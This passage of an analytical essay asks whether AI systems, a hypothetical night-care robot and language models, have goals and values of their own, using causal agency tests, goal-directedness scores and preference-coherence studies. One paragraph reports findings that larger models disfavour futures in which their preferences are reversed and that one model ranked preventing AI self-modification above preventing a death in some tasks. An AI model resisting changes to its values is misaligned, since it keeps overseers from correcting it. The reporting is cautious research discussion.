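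The test's result for the night-care robot depends on the robot's design. Suppose patients began to spit out any medicine they were woken for. If a pharmacist had typed in the health score of 8, the robot would keep waking them until the pharmacist changed the number. A robot whose health module predicted the effects of a dose from up-to-date observations would lower the score itself and stop, so it would count as an agent without the pharmacist's help. But its goal would still be the one the hospital gave it, so the test can show that a system acts for a goal without showing whose goal it is.

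Language models are harder to classify. A deployed model's weights are usually frozen, like those of the finished program, but a user can tell it that an action now has a different effect. Kenton and colleagues mention that people are easy to inform in this way, and a model that acted on the news would be adapting in a similar sense. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers change a decisive item in the agent's memory or plan and check whether its final action changes to match. They also change irrelevant details, which should not affect the action. The paper explicitly does not claim that the models have agency.

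The causal test's result depends on which variables count as mechanisms, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that nothing settles this. One can draw the same causal structure with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. The test therefore has some of the same dependence on the observer as List's test of explanatory need. The paper avoids this problem by defining its own measure for ordinary causal diagrams.

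Goal-directedness may also come in degrees. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does at a task with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. Suppose a robot would deliver 2 out of 10 doses on time by choosing at random, and 8 by making full use of its skills. If it delivered 5, it would score 0.5. A clumsy robot that did its best would score 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour in altered surroundings with attempts to find the goal in the model's internal activity.

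### What coherence can and can't prove

The original night-care robot would get a perfect score on any test of coherence. It ranks the three actions by their totals, so the ranking has no cycles. Because every weight is positive, raising one module's score for an action can never make the robot less likely to choose it. Rewording the options has no effect because the program doesn't read text. But if the technician swapped two of the weights overnight, the robot would have a different ranking the next morning and do just as well on the same tests, so coherence is evidence that a system has a ranking but doesn't show whose ranking it is.

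Coherence is more interesting in a language model because nobody wrote the model's ranking down. That removes one reason to attribute the ranking to the designer, but it could still have other sources outside the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of larger models resemble one another, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. The rankings are also easy to change. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's agreement with the assembly on other questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

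One finding by Mazeika and colleagues bears on whether a model's values are its own. They asked models to rank futures in which one of the model's preferences had been reversed. Larger models showed a stronger tendency to rank a future lower when they held the reversed preference strongly. This looks like an attitude toward one's own values, and the night-care robot has no such attitude. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't show models actively resisting changes, and the attitude may not be stable. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three settings. This much variation between tasks makes the model seem only weakly attached to the principle.

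Incoherent answers don't prove that a model lacks values, because people are incoherent too. Experiments have long shown that the order of options affects people's choices. Ajayi and colleagues compare their models with a perfectly consistent valuer, which would score nearly 100%, but a person might score well below that. Chawla and colleagues give a human figure of about 2.6 rankings for the Moral Machine, but it comes from many people's pooled answers, so we can learn little from it about how consistent each person was.

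Incoherence undermines precise claims such as the rate of ten lives to one. If the rate more than doubles between a news article and a Reddit post, it isn't a fixed property of the model. If the order itself changes from task to task, the model may have no single ranking of its own, although it can still have one where the order holds.

People can also notice that their preferences conflict and decide which to give up. A nurse who found that she valued six hours of a patient's sleep less than four hours might correct herself. The gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 models hint at something similar, but Ajayi and colleagues sent every comparison as a separate request, so they never showed the models their contradictory answers. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models would correct one answer to fit another and then keep to the correction.
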